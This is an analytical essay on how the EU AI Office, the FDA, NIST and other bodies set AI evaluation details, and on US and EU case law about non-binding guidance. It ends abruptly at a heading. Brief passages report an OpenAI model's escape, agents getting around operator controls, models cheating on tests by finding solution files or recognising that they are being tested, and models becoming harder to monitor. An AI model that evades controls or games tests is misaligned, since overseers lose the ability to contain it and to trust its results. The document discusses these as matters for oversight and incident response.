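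The AI Office has come closer to test details in its work on evaluators. In July 2026 it held an online workshop on how to score external evaluators for their qualifications and independence. It chose 20 organisations after a public call, and experts from 19 took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, and the Office responded at the workshop and in a written report. The report expresses the Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. A scoring system could affect whose results the Office believes, though it does not determine how many times to run a test. A provider that hired a low-scoring evaluator would break no rule, but its evidence might count for less.

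The next workshop, planned for January 2027, is about embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, what they may publish and on what grounds a provider may redact their findings. Anyone may submit a proposal, and the AI Office will select participants from those who do. It will also combine the proposals into a document for participants to comment on. So far the Office has only asked questions, but political interest in the idea is growing. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

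The AI Office's FAQ collects questions from webinars and stakeholder consultations, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by a digital-policy project. It covers topics such as modified models, energy use and the reporting of serious incidents. On testing, a companion FAQ from the European Commission does little more than paraphrase Article 55. In the Act, the phrase "reflecting the state of the art" could apply to both the protocols and the tools, but the FAQ's version, "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", requires only the tools to be up to date. This is probably a drafting accident, but a provider with an old protocol could quote the FAQ's wording.

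The AI Office may well give its most specific expectations in technical compliance dialogues, its private discussions with individual providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Office has held these since 2025 and regards them as its "first tool of choice". It planned to intensify them after its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and to use those powers where dialogue is not enough. In a dialogue, an official can look at one model's test results and object that the testers made too few attempts, which is more precise than any general document could be. But competitors, outside evaluators and researchers don't hear the objection, and two providers could receive different advice without knowing it.

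The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Huxiu reports that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not published the full list. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

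These requests carry much more legal weight than the other items in the table. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to answer or for supplying false or incomplete information. But the requests don't set rules for testing: a provider asked how it elicits a model's abilities has to answer truthfully, but the request alone does not oblige it to elicit them differently.

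Companies nevertheless treat the questions as a guide to what the Office wants. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers from them that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked about their recent safety incidents, including how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Other providers could reasonably take these questions as a hint about what to test next.

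### How this compares with the FDA's procedure

The FDA has one binding regulation for all its guidance, and the AI Office has no equivalent. Before issuing the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission consulted the public for a month on a paper that set out its preliminary approach. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI Office describes this paper as a working document that "does not prejudge the final decision". The Commission also consulted the member states and a pool of experts, but it did not publish a full draft, which the FDA would normally have to do.

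Some of the content was therefore new when it appeared. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a comparison by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the procedures for contesting a model's classification among the additions. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, also records several changes of position. The shift from 10^22 to 10^23 suggests that the Commission was willing to reconsider after consulting, but companies could not comment on the new provisions beforehand.

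The Commission sometimes publishes full drafts. Mayer Brown reports that it issued its guidelines on high-risk AI systems as a draft in May 2026. Uuk describes another case from November, a draft template for assessing how certain AI systems affect fundamental rights. The public has until 15 January 2027 to comment, and organisations that will have to use the template could volunteer to try it out first. Such a trial goes beyond what the FDA's regulation requires, but the FDA must normally follow its procedure, whereas the AI Office can decide each time how much to consult.

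The Commission also has more freedom in its wording than the FDA, which can use "must" only for existing legal duties. In its guidelines, the Commission writes that non-signatories "will have to report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office". The Act requires them to demonstrate adequate alternative means, so the Commission may just be interpreting that duty. It then writes that they are "expected to explain" how their measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis. A reader has to check the Act to find out which of these steps is compulsory, whereas under the FDA's rules the choice of verb would be a clearer signal.

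The AI Office also has no rule like the FDA's ban on announcing new expectations in speeches or letters. Its August requests went to a large part of the industry, and lawyers have been studying them for clues. An FDA-style rule would still let the Office ask questions and talk to individual providers, but it would push the Office to publish any expectation it had begun to apply to everyone. Providers in dialogue with the Office also lack the protections that firms have against FDA staff who depart from guidance or treat it as binding.

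In other respects the European practice is better. The Commission explains many of its choices in the guidelines, including why it raised the 10^23 figure, and gives examples of models that are in or out of scope. The AI Office answered workshop participants' concerns in writing, which the FDA refused to promise people who comment on its guidance. A provider that contests its classification sees a draft decision, has a right to be heard and receives reasons. The Commission also at least offers lighter supervision to companies that follow the Code, whereas the FDA refused to create a safe harbour.

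The Commission was also faster, completing the guidelines 87 days after opening the consultation, whereas the FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices was still unfinished after almost 21 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, because its draft covers test data, study design and statistics, which the Commission left out of its guidelines. The AI Office took just over three months to produce a report from its evaluator workshop, which covers who should test, an easier subject than how to test.

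The AI Office could also use the procedure it chose for the fundamental rights template (a public draft, comments and a trial) for test details. A modest place to start would be Martino Lena's proposal for a public taxonomy of the choices providers make, such as when to stop testing. The taxonomy would make these choices visible without the Office prescribing any of them. Providers would then report on the same set of decisions, and the Office could compare their practices before recommending one.

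## Testing documents published by AI safety institutes

The FDA and the AI Office write guidance about laws they enforce. Most AI safety institutes don't enforce any laws, so they can't tell a developer how a regulator will use its powers or what it will treat as a violation. Their testing documents contain measurement advice from people who test models. A developer that ignores the advice doesn't break any rules, although outsiders may find its results less convincing.

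Much of this material comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce that houses CAISI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the commerce secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines and best practices and to help industry write voluntary standards. That task doesn't include ordering anyone to run a test. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its main documents on test methods predate the change.

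### How to run and report a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft called NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks that are scored by software. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The draft is intended for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. CAISI arranged the practices in three stages. The Box Commons, a small group interested in certifying AI agents, counts nine practices in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

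Evaluators begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that they then choose a benchmark and record whether it measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it. A written virology exam, for instance, measures knowledge directly but is only a proxy for the ability to help in a laboratory. CAISI considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with answers that software can verify, and less suitable when a person works with the model. An evaluator who wants to know how far a novice gets with a model's help therefore needs another kind of test.

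The middle stage covers the test protocol, the code, the test runs and debugging. CAISI wants protocols to allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, control costs and, where the purpose calls for it, draw out the model's best performance. These aims can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes scores easier to compare, but it may suit one model and hide another's abilities. For agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), evaluators also choose the scaffolding, limits on time and money, and a rule for when to stop. The choice of whether to allow internet access is especially important because a model may look up the answers.

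In the last stage, evaluators analyse and report the results. CAISI recommends that they give a confidence interval or standard error with each score and claim no more than the benchmark supports. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average. It classes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. This label could help a regulator, since it is easier to require what competent testers already do than what a few are trying out.

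Article 55 of the AI Act leaves many of these choices about test details open. CAISI identifies them and explains what depends on them, but usually lets the evaluator decide. The Box Commons points out that the draft does not cover certification, which would need pass marks and rules on evaluators' independence. The group also found nothing in it on how often to repeat a test or which changes to a model should trigger a new one.

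CAISI invited comments until 31 March 2026 but did not plan to publish them, so the public ones are mostly those their senders released. Several commenters wanted CAISI to ask more of evaluators. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy hides how reliably a model behaves. An agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same 30% of tasks, which developers can then work on, or it may fail unpredictably on any task, which users can't plan around.

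The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary. They want repeated runs to be standard in every protocol, whereas CAISI treats the number of runs as a choice that balances cost against uncertainty. They also want evaluators to report the worst failures separately, because an average gives a deleted database the same weight as a badly formatted answer.

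The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations signed the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which concerns what evaluators choose to measure. The Alliance tried the draft guidance on models that recommend houses to buyers. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, because a well-run test can still miss racial steering if nobody planned to look for it. Staff who checked the raw data by hand also found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

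The signatories want tests for discrimination, stricter standards for uses such as lending and criminal justice, and mandatory monitoring after release. CAISI has no power to require any of this, but the signatories still have a practical reason to ask, because they expect developers to optimise their models for whatever evaluators measure.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

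If a law set a limit on a benchmark score, the regulator would have to decide what the score refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two possible meanings. A score can refer to benchmark accuracy, which is a model's success rate on the exact questions in the benchmark, or to generalised accuracy, which is its success rate on all the questions of the same kind that might have been included.

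Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one, so its benchmark accuracy is 60%. A measured score can differ from 60% because the model's answers vary between runs, and running each question more times reduces that error. A score can also misrepresent the wider set of questions if the benchmark happens to include too many easy ones, and more runs of the same 100 questions can't correct that error.

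The calculation needs two variances. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an easy question and 0.21 for a hard one, or 0.15 on average. The success rates of 90% and 30% also vary around their mean of 60%, with a variance of 0.09. For n questions and k runs of each, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.15/(nk)) for benchmark accuracy and 1.96 × √(0.09/n + 0.15/(nk)) for generalised accuracy. For 100 questions, the formulas give these margins in percentage points:

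| Runs of each question | Margin for these 100 questions | Margin for questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.6 | ±9.6 |
| 10 | ±2.4 | ±6.4 |
| 100 | ±0.8 | ±5.9 |

Even with unlimited runs, the margin for generalised accuracy would stay at about 5.9 points. To reduce it to 3 points with ten runs per question, the evaluator would need about 450 questions.

Suppose a regulator wants to be confident that a model scores below 65% on a 100-question test of dangerous knowledge, and the model scores 60% after ten runs of each question. The interval for its accuracy on these 100 questions runs from about 57.6% to 62.4%, so the model meets the limit. The interval for its accuracy on similar questions, called generalised accuracy, runs from about 53.6% to 66.4%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is above the limit. A rule that only requires "a score below 65%" doesn't specify which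 interval to use, so the same data can support opposite decisions. Generalised accuracy is usually more relevant to misuse, since a person with bad intentions won't ask only the questions in the benchmark.

Evaluators often calculate the average score's margin of error from the spread of results across questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows that this margin is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the report's example, an evaluator with only one run per question would report ±9.6 points for both, because a single run can't separate the model's inconsistency from differences between questions.

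Keller and colleagues also propose a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. They applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins but required more assumptions about the data. It also showed that, although the models scored roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic problems, their answers to any one table problem were more consistent from run to run. The Princeton researchers make a similar point about reliability.

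No formula can correct for a badly chosen benchmark. The margin for generalised accuracy is valid only if the questions represent the wider set. If they are unusually easy, the accuracy estimate will be precise but too high. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to which questions were hard for the models. A regulator that required "a representative set of difficult questions" could therefore not rely on those labels alone.

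### Advice on elicitation from the international network

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies whose ten members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Members discussed automated testing in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. They completed their first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on NIST AI 800-2, still in its January draft, and adds more guidance for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation.

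The central advice on elicitation comes from the UK institute's protocol, in which evaluators divide a benchmark into three separate parts. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, and typically 70–80% to try out prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test and don't look at them beforehand.

Without this separation, a tester who tries many prompts will partly select for luck. Suppose that 20 prompts work equally well, and that each gives the model a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The best of the 20 scores will average about 69%. If the tester reports that score, the model will look about nine points better than it is. Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh set of questions removes this error.

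The separation also makes the final result less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves only 40 to 60 for the final test. With 50 questions, each run once, a score of 60% has a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points for questions of the same kind. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. With a very large benchmark, testers can keep a bigger share for the final test. If a regulator copied the percentages into a rule without this qualification, some small tests would be too imprecise to be of much use.

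The network also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, with their reasons. Evaluators should keep full logs and note the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it, since the same model can perform worse on a badly configured service. If one AI model grades another's answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades. Evaluators should also look for cheating, such as a model finding a solution file left in the test environment, and report any signs that a model had identified the task as a test.

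In other work, the UK institute found that models succeeded more often at cybersecurity tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same written procedure and get different results because one paid for longer attempts, so an elicitation rule would also need to specify a budget. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

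The UK institute also publishes tools, including the evaluation software Inspect and an Engineering Playbook that it released in 2026. Software like Inspect handles errors and records results in a uniform way, so sharing it removes some differences that would remain if testers had only written advice. A regulator could ask for logs in a common format without choosing the test. The default settings would then matter, because many testers would probably leave them unchanged.

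The network's document covers only part of what Article 55 requires, so a provider could follow it closely and still have a large part of its legal duty left to meet. It deals with ready-made tests that software can score, and excludes the adversarial testing that the article requires. It also leaves out the design of new tests, studies of how much a model helps people, and most of what is specific to testing agents.

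American agencies have started to fill two of these gaps. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a first draft on measuring uplift, which is how much a model's help improves what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline for comments.

Tests of agents can also cause harm, as the OpenAI model's escape showed. In October, CAISI and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent gets around its operator's controls without being told to (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). They include monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking containment before work resumes. Notifying the government is also one of the ten, so this document doesn't require it.

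### What a regulator could copy

NIST's newest general framework on testing gives organisations even more freedom. NIST published a draft of the framework, NIST AI 200-2 or "TEVV-Athlon" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), in August 2026. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes four stages in which an organisation designs its own assessment instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. The organisation starts with its objectives, then defines the measurements, carries them out and examines the evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies not to treat the result as proof that a system has "passed".

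The table compares the documents as possible material for a legal requirement.

| Document | Scope | Numbers | Pass mark | Part closest to a usable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | The evaluator chooses the number of runs and the budget | None | Report settings and uncertainty |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark scores | Methods for calculating margins of error | None | State which accuracy the score refers to |
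| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Many kinds of AI system | Each organisation chooses | None | Write down objectives before testing |
| The network's best practice | Existing automated tests | Rules of thumb for dividing the questions | None, as interpreting results is out of scope | Keep logs and a separate set of final questions |

The advice on records is the easiest to turn into law. A regulator could replace "should" with "must" and require records of the model version, the settings tried, the number of runs, the margin of error and the full logs. An inspector could check each of these without judging whether the test was good. Such a rule would fill the gap in Article 55 on what providers must document.

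The advice on effort is much harder to turn into a binding rule because the institutes wrote it for evaluators who want an accurate answer. Telling those evaluators to balance the number of runs against their budget is sensible. In a binding rule, the same sentence would let a developer with a reason to prefer a low score do little testing and cite the cost. The regulator would have to add a minimum, which the institutes have not supplied.

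The institutes' testing documents have not set a pass mark, and better measurement alone would not produce one. Whether a 10% success rate on a dangerous task is acceptable depends on how much harm could follow, who can use the model and what else protects the public. Legislators or regulators have to make that judgement. Once they have set a pass mark, an institute can tell them how many questions and runs they need to find out whether a model meets it.

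### China's question banks and pass rates

In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a technical document that includes the numbers the institutes leave out. The document, TC260-003, covers basic security requirements for generative AI services. It is not a law, but China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, backs it.

Under TC260-003, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and invasion of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each group, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions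 it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit keeps a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

These samples are large enough to distinguish between fairly similar services. A service whose answers are acceptable 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 random questions, while one at 92% has about a 99% chance. But the provider writes the questions, so it can raise its pass rate by writing easier ones. A model can also reach 90% overall while doing badly on one risk. The test mostly measures whether ordinary answers are acceptable, which shows little about what a determined expert could get out of the model.

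The filing process makes TC260-003 hard to avoid. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers of services to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. TC260-003 instructs providers to assess themselves against its criteria when they file and to submit the report. A provider that preferred another method would have to justify it to the officials whose approval it needs to launch.

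A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Like TC260-003, it uses question banks and minimum pass rates. The duty to file still comes from the interim measures.

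## What legal force a non-binding document has

When an authority calls a document non-binding, it may mean that firms need not follow it, that the authority itself may depart from it, or that courts may disregard it. A document that firms need not follow can still bind the authority. American and European courts give similar answers on whether guidance binds firms, but they disagree about what follows when an authority commits itself to its own guidance.

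| Does the document bind … | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| the firm? | No. If the agency treats it as binding, a court can strike it down as an unlawful rule | No. A firm breaks the law only if it breaches the statute or another binding act |
| the authority? | Not the agency as a whole. Courts disagree about its staff | Partly. The authority needs a good reason to depart from guidelines it has published |
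| the court? | No | No, but national courts must take it into consideration |

### The American exemption for guidance

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires US agencies to use notice and comment for legislative rules. It exempts "general statements of policy" and "interpretative rules" but doesn't define either term. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo quotes widely used definitions from the Attorney General's 1947 manual. Under these definitions, an agency issues a policy statement to tell the public how it proposes to use a discretionary power, and an interpretive rule to tell the public how it reads a statute or regulation.

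Suppose an American statute required "adversarial testing" of AI models, as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does. If the agency enforcing it announced that it would prioritize investigating developers who had run fewer than 300 attempts per task, that would be a policy statement. An announcement that "adversarial testing" means testing by people who did not train the model would be an interpretive rule.

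Everyone agrees that a policy statement must leave the agency free to decide each case on its merits, but whether an interpretive rule must do the same is disputed. According to Parrillo, some courts require this flexibility, but more let an agency apply interpretive rules as rigidly as legislative ones. The argument for rigidity is that an interpretive rule adds nothing new. If the statute means that outsiders must do the testing, for example, the duty comes from the statute, and the agency has no discretion to waive it. But an agency can present a new demand as a reading of a vague phrase, and so impose it without asking for public comments.

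Numbers are especially hard to present as interpretation. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court considered a regulation that required enclosures to be strong enough for the animals in them. The department had told its inspectors that this meant a fence at least eight feet high around dangerous animals. The court held that the department could not derive eight feet from "strong enough" by interpretation alone, because another height would have fitted the words equally well. The same objection applies to an agency that reads "300 attempts" into "state of the art". An American agency would therefore have to put most numerical test details in a policy statement or take them through notice and comment.

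Courts also disagree about whether guidance can bind an agency's own staff. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports that some courts want even frontline officials to be free to depart from guidance. On a more modest view, it is enough that a firm can appeal to a supervisor who has that freedom. The FDA's regulation fits the modest view better, because it requires staff to have a reason and a supervisor's agreement before they depart from guidance. The study also looked at three other agencies, which deal with employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. Officials at all three thought guidance had to bind frontline staff so that similar cases would be treated alike.

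Guidance does not bind American courts either. An agency that applies a policy statement to a firm has to defend the policy on its merits, as if it had never published the statement. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive.

### When guidance becomes an unlawful rule

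Judges have complained for decades that the line between guidance and legislative rules is hard to find. One court described it as "enshrouded in considerable smog". Three rulings by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, show how judges decide which side of the line a document falls on. All three concern limits or measurements, so they are close to the problem of AI test details.

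The earliest case is the D.C. Circuit's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). Moulds on corn can produce poisons called aflatoxins, and some contamination is unavoidable. The FDA had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion without notice and comment. Producers who exceeded it could face enforcement. A group of organisations and private citizens from outside the regulated industry sued.

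The FDA argued that its action level bound nobody. If it took a producer to court, it would still have to prove that the corn was "adulterated" under the statute, and proof of more than 20 parts per billion would not be enough. The judges accepted this but ruled against the agency because its regulation described action levels as defining when food was adulterated. The agency also granted exceptions to the level, which would have been pointless if producers were free to exceed it, and it had announced that corn above the level "may not be shipped in interstate commerce".

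The court was most concerned that the action level limited the FDA's own discretion. The agency's lawyers conceded that it would be very difficult to prosecute a producer whose corn was below 20 parts per billion. In the court's view, the FDA had "bound itself", and a statement that narrows an agency's discretion this much is a legislative rule. The agency could keep using action levels, but it would have to put them through notice and comment or stop treating them as binding.

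Judge Kenneth Starr disagreed with this part of the ruling. He would have asked only whether the action level had the force of law in a later case against a producer. Under that test it did not, because the FDA would still have to prove adulteration. His test is easier to apply and would give agencies more room to publish exact numbers. But an agency could then enforce a number rigidly for years without consulting anyone, as long as it was careful about what it argued in court.

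The FDA's 2008 diabetes guidance set limits that were just as exact, 1.8 and 1.3, but it would probably have passed the majority's test because the agency kept its discretion whether a result fell above or below each limit.

The D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) is the closest of the three to AI testing, because the dispute was about how often and by what method firms must test. Factories and power stations need permits from state authorities, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can object to a permit. A 1992 regulation required a permit to include periodic monitoring if the underlying emission standard had no periodic testing. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a broader 19-page guidance document, under which state authorities were to check whether the testing in existing standards was good enough and add more if it was not.

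The practical difference was considerable. Some standards called for a trained observer to judge the opacity of smoke by eye. Firms told the court that state officials, relying on the guidance, were insisting on instruments that measured opacity continuously, and the EPA did not dispute this. Firms also said that a single test of chimney gases cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 a test, moving from yearly to monthly testing would raise the annual cost from $20,000 to $240,000.

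The EPA replied that judges could not review its guidance because it was not binding. The court looked instead at how the agency used the document. It considered the guidance binding in practice if the EPA treated it like a legislative rule, based enforcement on it, or led firms and state authorities to believe that it would reject permits that did not comply. The judges thought that everything before the last paragraph "reads like a ukase", a decree of the Russian tsars. The last paragraph was a disclaimer that the EPA had put on all its guidance since 1991, and the judges dismissed it as boilerplate.

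The EPA also pointed out that it could change the guidance at any time. The judges answered that all laws can change. The main reason for putting AI test details in guidance is that an authority can revise them quickly, but guidance that is easy to revise can still be binding.

The court concluded that the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 regulation, which it could do only through the rulemaking procedure. It considered test methods and the frequency of testing "surely 'substantive' requirements", partly because a new way of measuring compliance can make the same limit stricter. Raising the number of attempts in an AI test has this effect. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and so looking safe, but practically no chance of failing 300 times in a row. An agency that raised the number of attempts from 20 to 300 would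 therefore change which models pass, even if it kept the same pass mark.

The EPA was more careful with the later guidance challenged in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). Surface coal mining makes nearby streams saltier, which raises their electrical conductivity and can harm aquatic life. In 2011 the EPA published guidance recommending that conductivity in the Appalachian region not exceed 300–500 microsiemens per centimetre. Two states, mining companies and trade associations sued, arguing among other things that the guidance was really a legislative rule.

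They lost. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that the most important factor was the guidance's legal effect on firms, and that it had none. State authorities and firms could ignore it without legal consequences. The EPA could not base enforcement on it, or even cite it in defence when a firm challenged the refusal of a permit. The document contained disclaimers throughout, and the court found no relevant commands in it. This emphasis on legal effect brings the ruling closer to Starr's 1987 dissent than to the majority opinion in that case.

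The mining companies objected that a recommendation from an agency with influence over permits leaves no real choice. The court accepted that firms might feel pressure because "the writing is on the wall", but it did not regard that pressure as a legal obligation. It also didn't decide whether the recommended limits were lawful. To contest them, a firm would have to wait until an authority refused it a permit and then challenge the refusal. Non-binding wording therefore protects an agency from early lawsuits, while a firm that doubts the recommendation must either follow it or risk its permit.

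### What the drafter can safely write

Firms want to know exactly which tests will satisfy the agency. But under these rulings, the more firmly the agency commits itself to an answer, the more likely a court is to treat the document as a legislative rule issued without the required notice and comment. The table applies the three rulings to different ways of writing the same test detail.

| Sentence in the guidance | What a firm learns | Risk that a US court strikes it down |
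|---|---|---|
| Developers should run enough attempts to support their conclusions. | Almost nothing | Very low |
| The agency generally considers 300 attempts per task sufficient, but developers may justify another number. | A usable target | Low, if staff really do consider other numbers |
| The agency will not question a result based on 300 attempts or more. | A target and some protection | Substantial, because the agency has bound itself |
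| The agency will reject any report with fewer than 300 attempts. | An exact minimum | High |

Guidance can contain an exact number and still survive in court. The EPA's conductivity limit of 300–500 microsiemens is about as specific as the FDA's aflatoxin limit of 20 parts per billion, but only the FDA's was struck down. The FDA had treated its limit as settled, whereas the EPA had left states free to ignore its own. An exact number does, however, make it easier to prove that an agency treats its guidance as binding. If an agency has recommended 300 attempts and rejected every report with fewer, a firm can show a judge that record. A firm could not show such a pattern if the guidance had asked only for "enough attempts".

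The second sentence in the table is probably the best wording an American agency can use without notice and comment. Agency staff then have to read and answer justifications for other numbers. If they never accept one, the sentence has the same effect in practice as the fourth.

The risk of losing in court is smaller than these cases suggest. Parrillo notes that only a tiny fraction of guidance is likely to be litigated, and that courts look mainly at whether the wording is mandatory and much less at how rigidly officials behave. An agency that writes "should" but acts as though it had written "must" will often avoid losing in court. The FDA's ban on words such as "must" in its guidance is thus good legal protection for the agency, though it may not protect firms.

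An agency that wants an exact and firm minimum can still use notice and comment. This takes longer than issuing guidance, although the difference can be smaller than it looks. The EPA issued its final monitoring guidance four years after circulating the first draft, then lost the disputed parts because it had not used notice and comment.

### How European courts treat an authority's own guidelines

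The EU has no general statute like the APA that makes the Commission choose between informal guidance and notice-and-comment rulemaking. European judges have therefore answered different questions about soft law: how courts should treat it, when an authority must follow it, and who can challenge it.

The leading case on the first point is *Grimaldi* (1989). Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, wanted a Belgian fund to recognise his hand condition as an occupational disease. He relied on Commission recommendations to the member states about such diseases. The Court of Justice ruled that the recommendations gave him no enforceable right, but that national courts had to take them into consideration, especially where they clarified national law or supplemented binding European rules.

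A judge who has to consider a document can still reject it. For AI models, the duty to consider will mostly matter in private lawsuits, because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For example, if someone harmed by a model sued its provider in a German court for careless testing, the judge could not simply ignore relevant Commission guidelines. The guidelines might help the provider if it had followed them and count against it if it had not.

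An authority is more closely tied to its own guidelines than a court is. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of insulated-pipe makers, the Court of Justice considered the Commission's 1998 guidelines on calculating fines. It ruled that an authority limits its own discretion when it publishes such rules and announces that it will apply them. If the authority then departs from them in a particular case without a good reason, it may breach general principles of EU law, such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations (a firm's justified trust in what an authority has led it to expect).

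This is almost the reverse of the American position. In *Young*, the FDA lost because it had committed itself to a number. In the EU, a similar commitment is lawful, and a firm can hold the authority to it. A European drafter can therefore state more firmly how the authority will behave, but has to expect firms to cite the document against the authority.

The pipe makers still lost on their main complaint, that the Commission had applied the 1998 guidelines to a cartel that began earlier. The Court thought a careful company could have foreseen a change in the level of fines. An authority can therefore revise its guidelines to firms' disadvantage. But the case was about penalties for conduct that had always been illegal. It would be harder to justify penalising a provider for using a test that the guidelines recommended at the time.

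Companies still argue from the European Commission's fining guidelines in court. In *Intel Corporation v Commission* (2025), Intel contested a fine of €376 million before the General Court of the European Union, and the 2006 guidelines were one of the points in dispute. The guidelines do not decide the outcome, because the court has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount and can replace the Commission's figure with its own.

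Competition law also has a test that an authority set out in guidance but did not always have to use. The as-efficient competitor test asks whether a rival with the same costs as a dominant company could match its prices without making a loss. The Commission set it out in a guidance paper in 2008. According to PYMNTS, the Commission ran the test in its original case against Intel but called it "not indispensable" for finding a violation. In July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a €4.125 billion fine against Google over Android. Macfarlanes' *Google Android*, a law firm's summary, reports that the judges did not regard the test as a universal precondition for finding abuse.

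The Commission can therefore prove a violation with other evidence, even where its guidance describes a particular test. But if it relies on the test, it has to defend the result. In 2017, in an earlier round of the Intel case, the Court of Justice sent the dispute back because the lower court had not examined Intel's criticisms of how the Commission had applied the test. Similarly, a good score on a recommended test would not rule out a finding against an AI provider, but the provider could make the Commission answer detailed objections to any test the Commission relied on.

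### Who can challenge soft law in the EU

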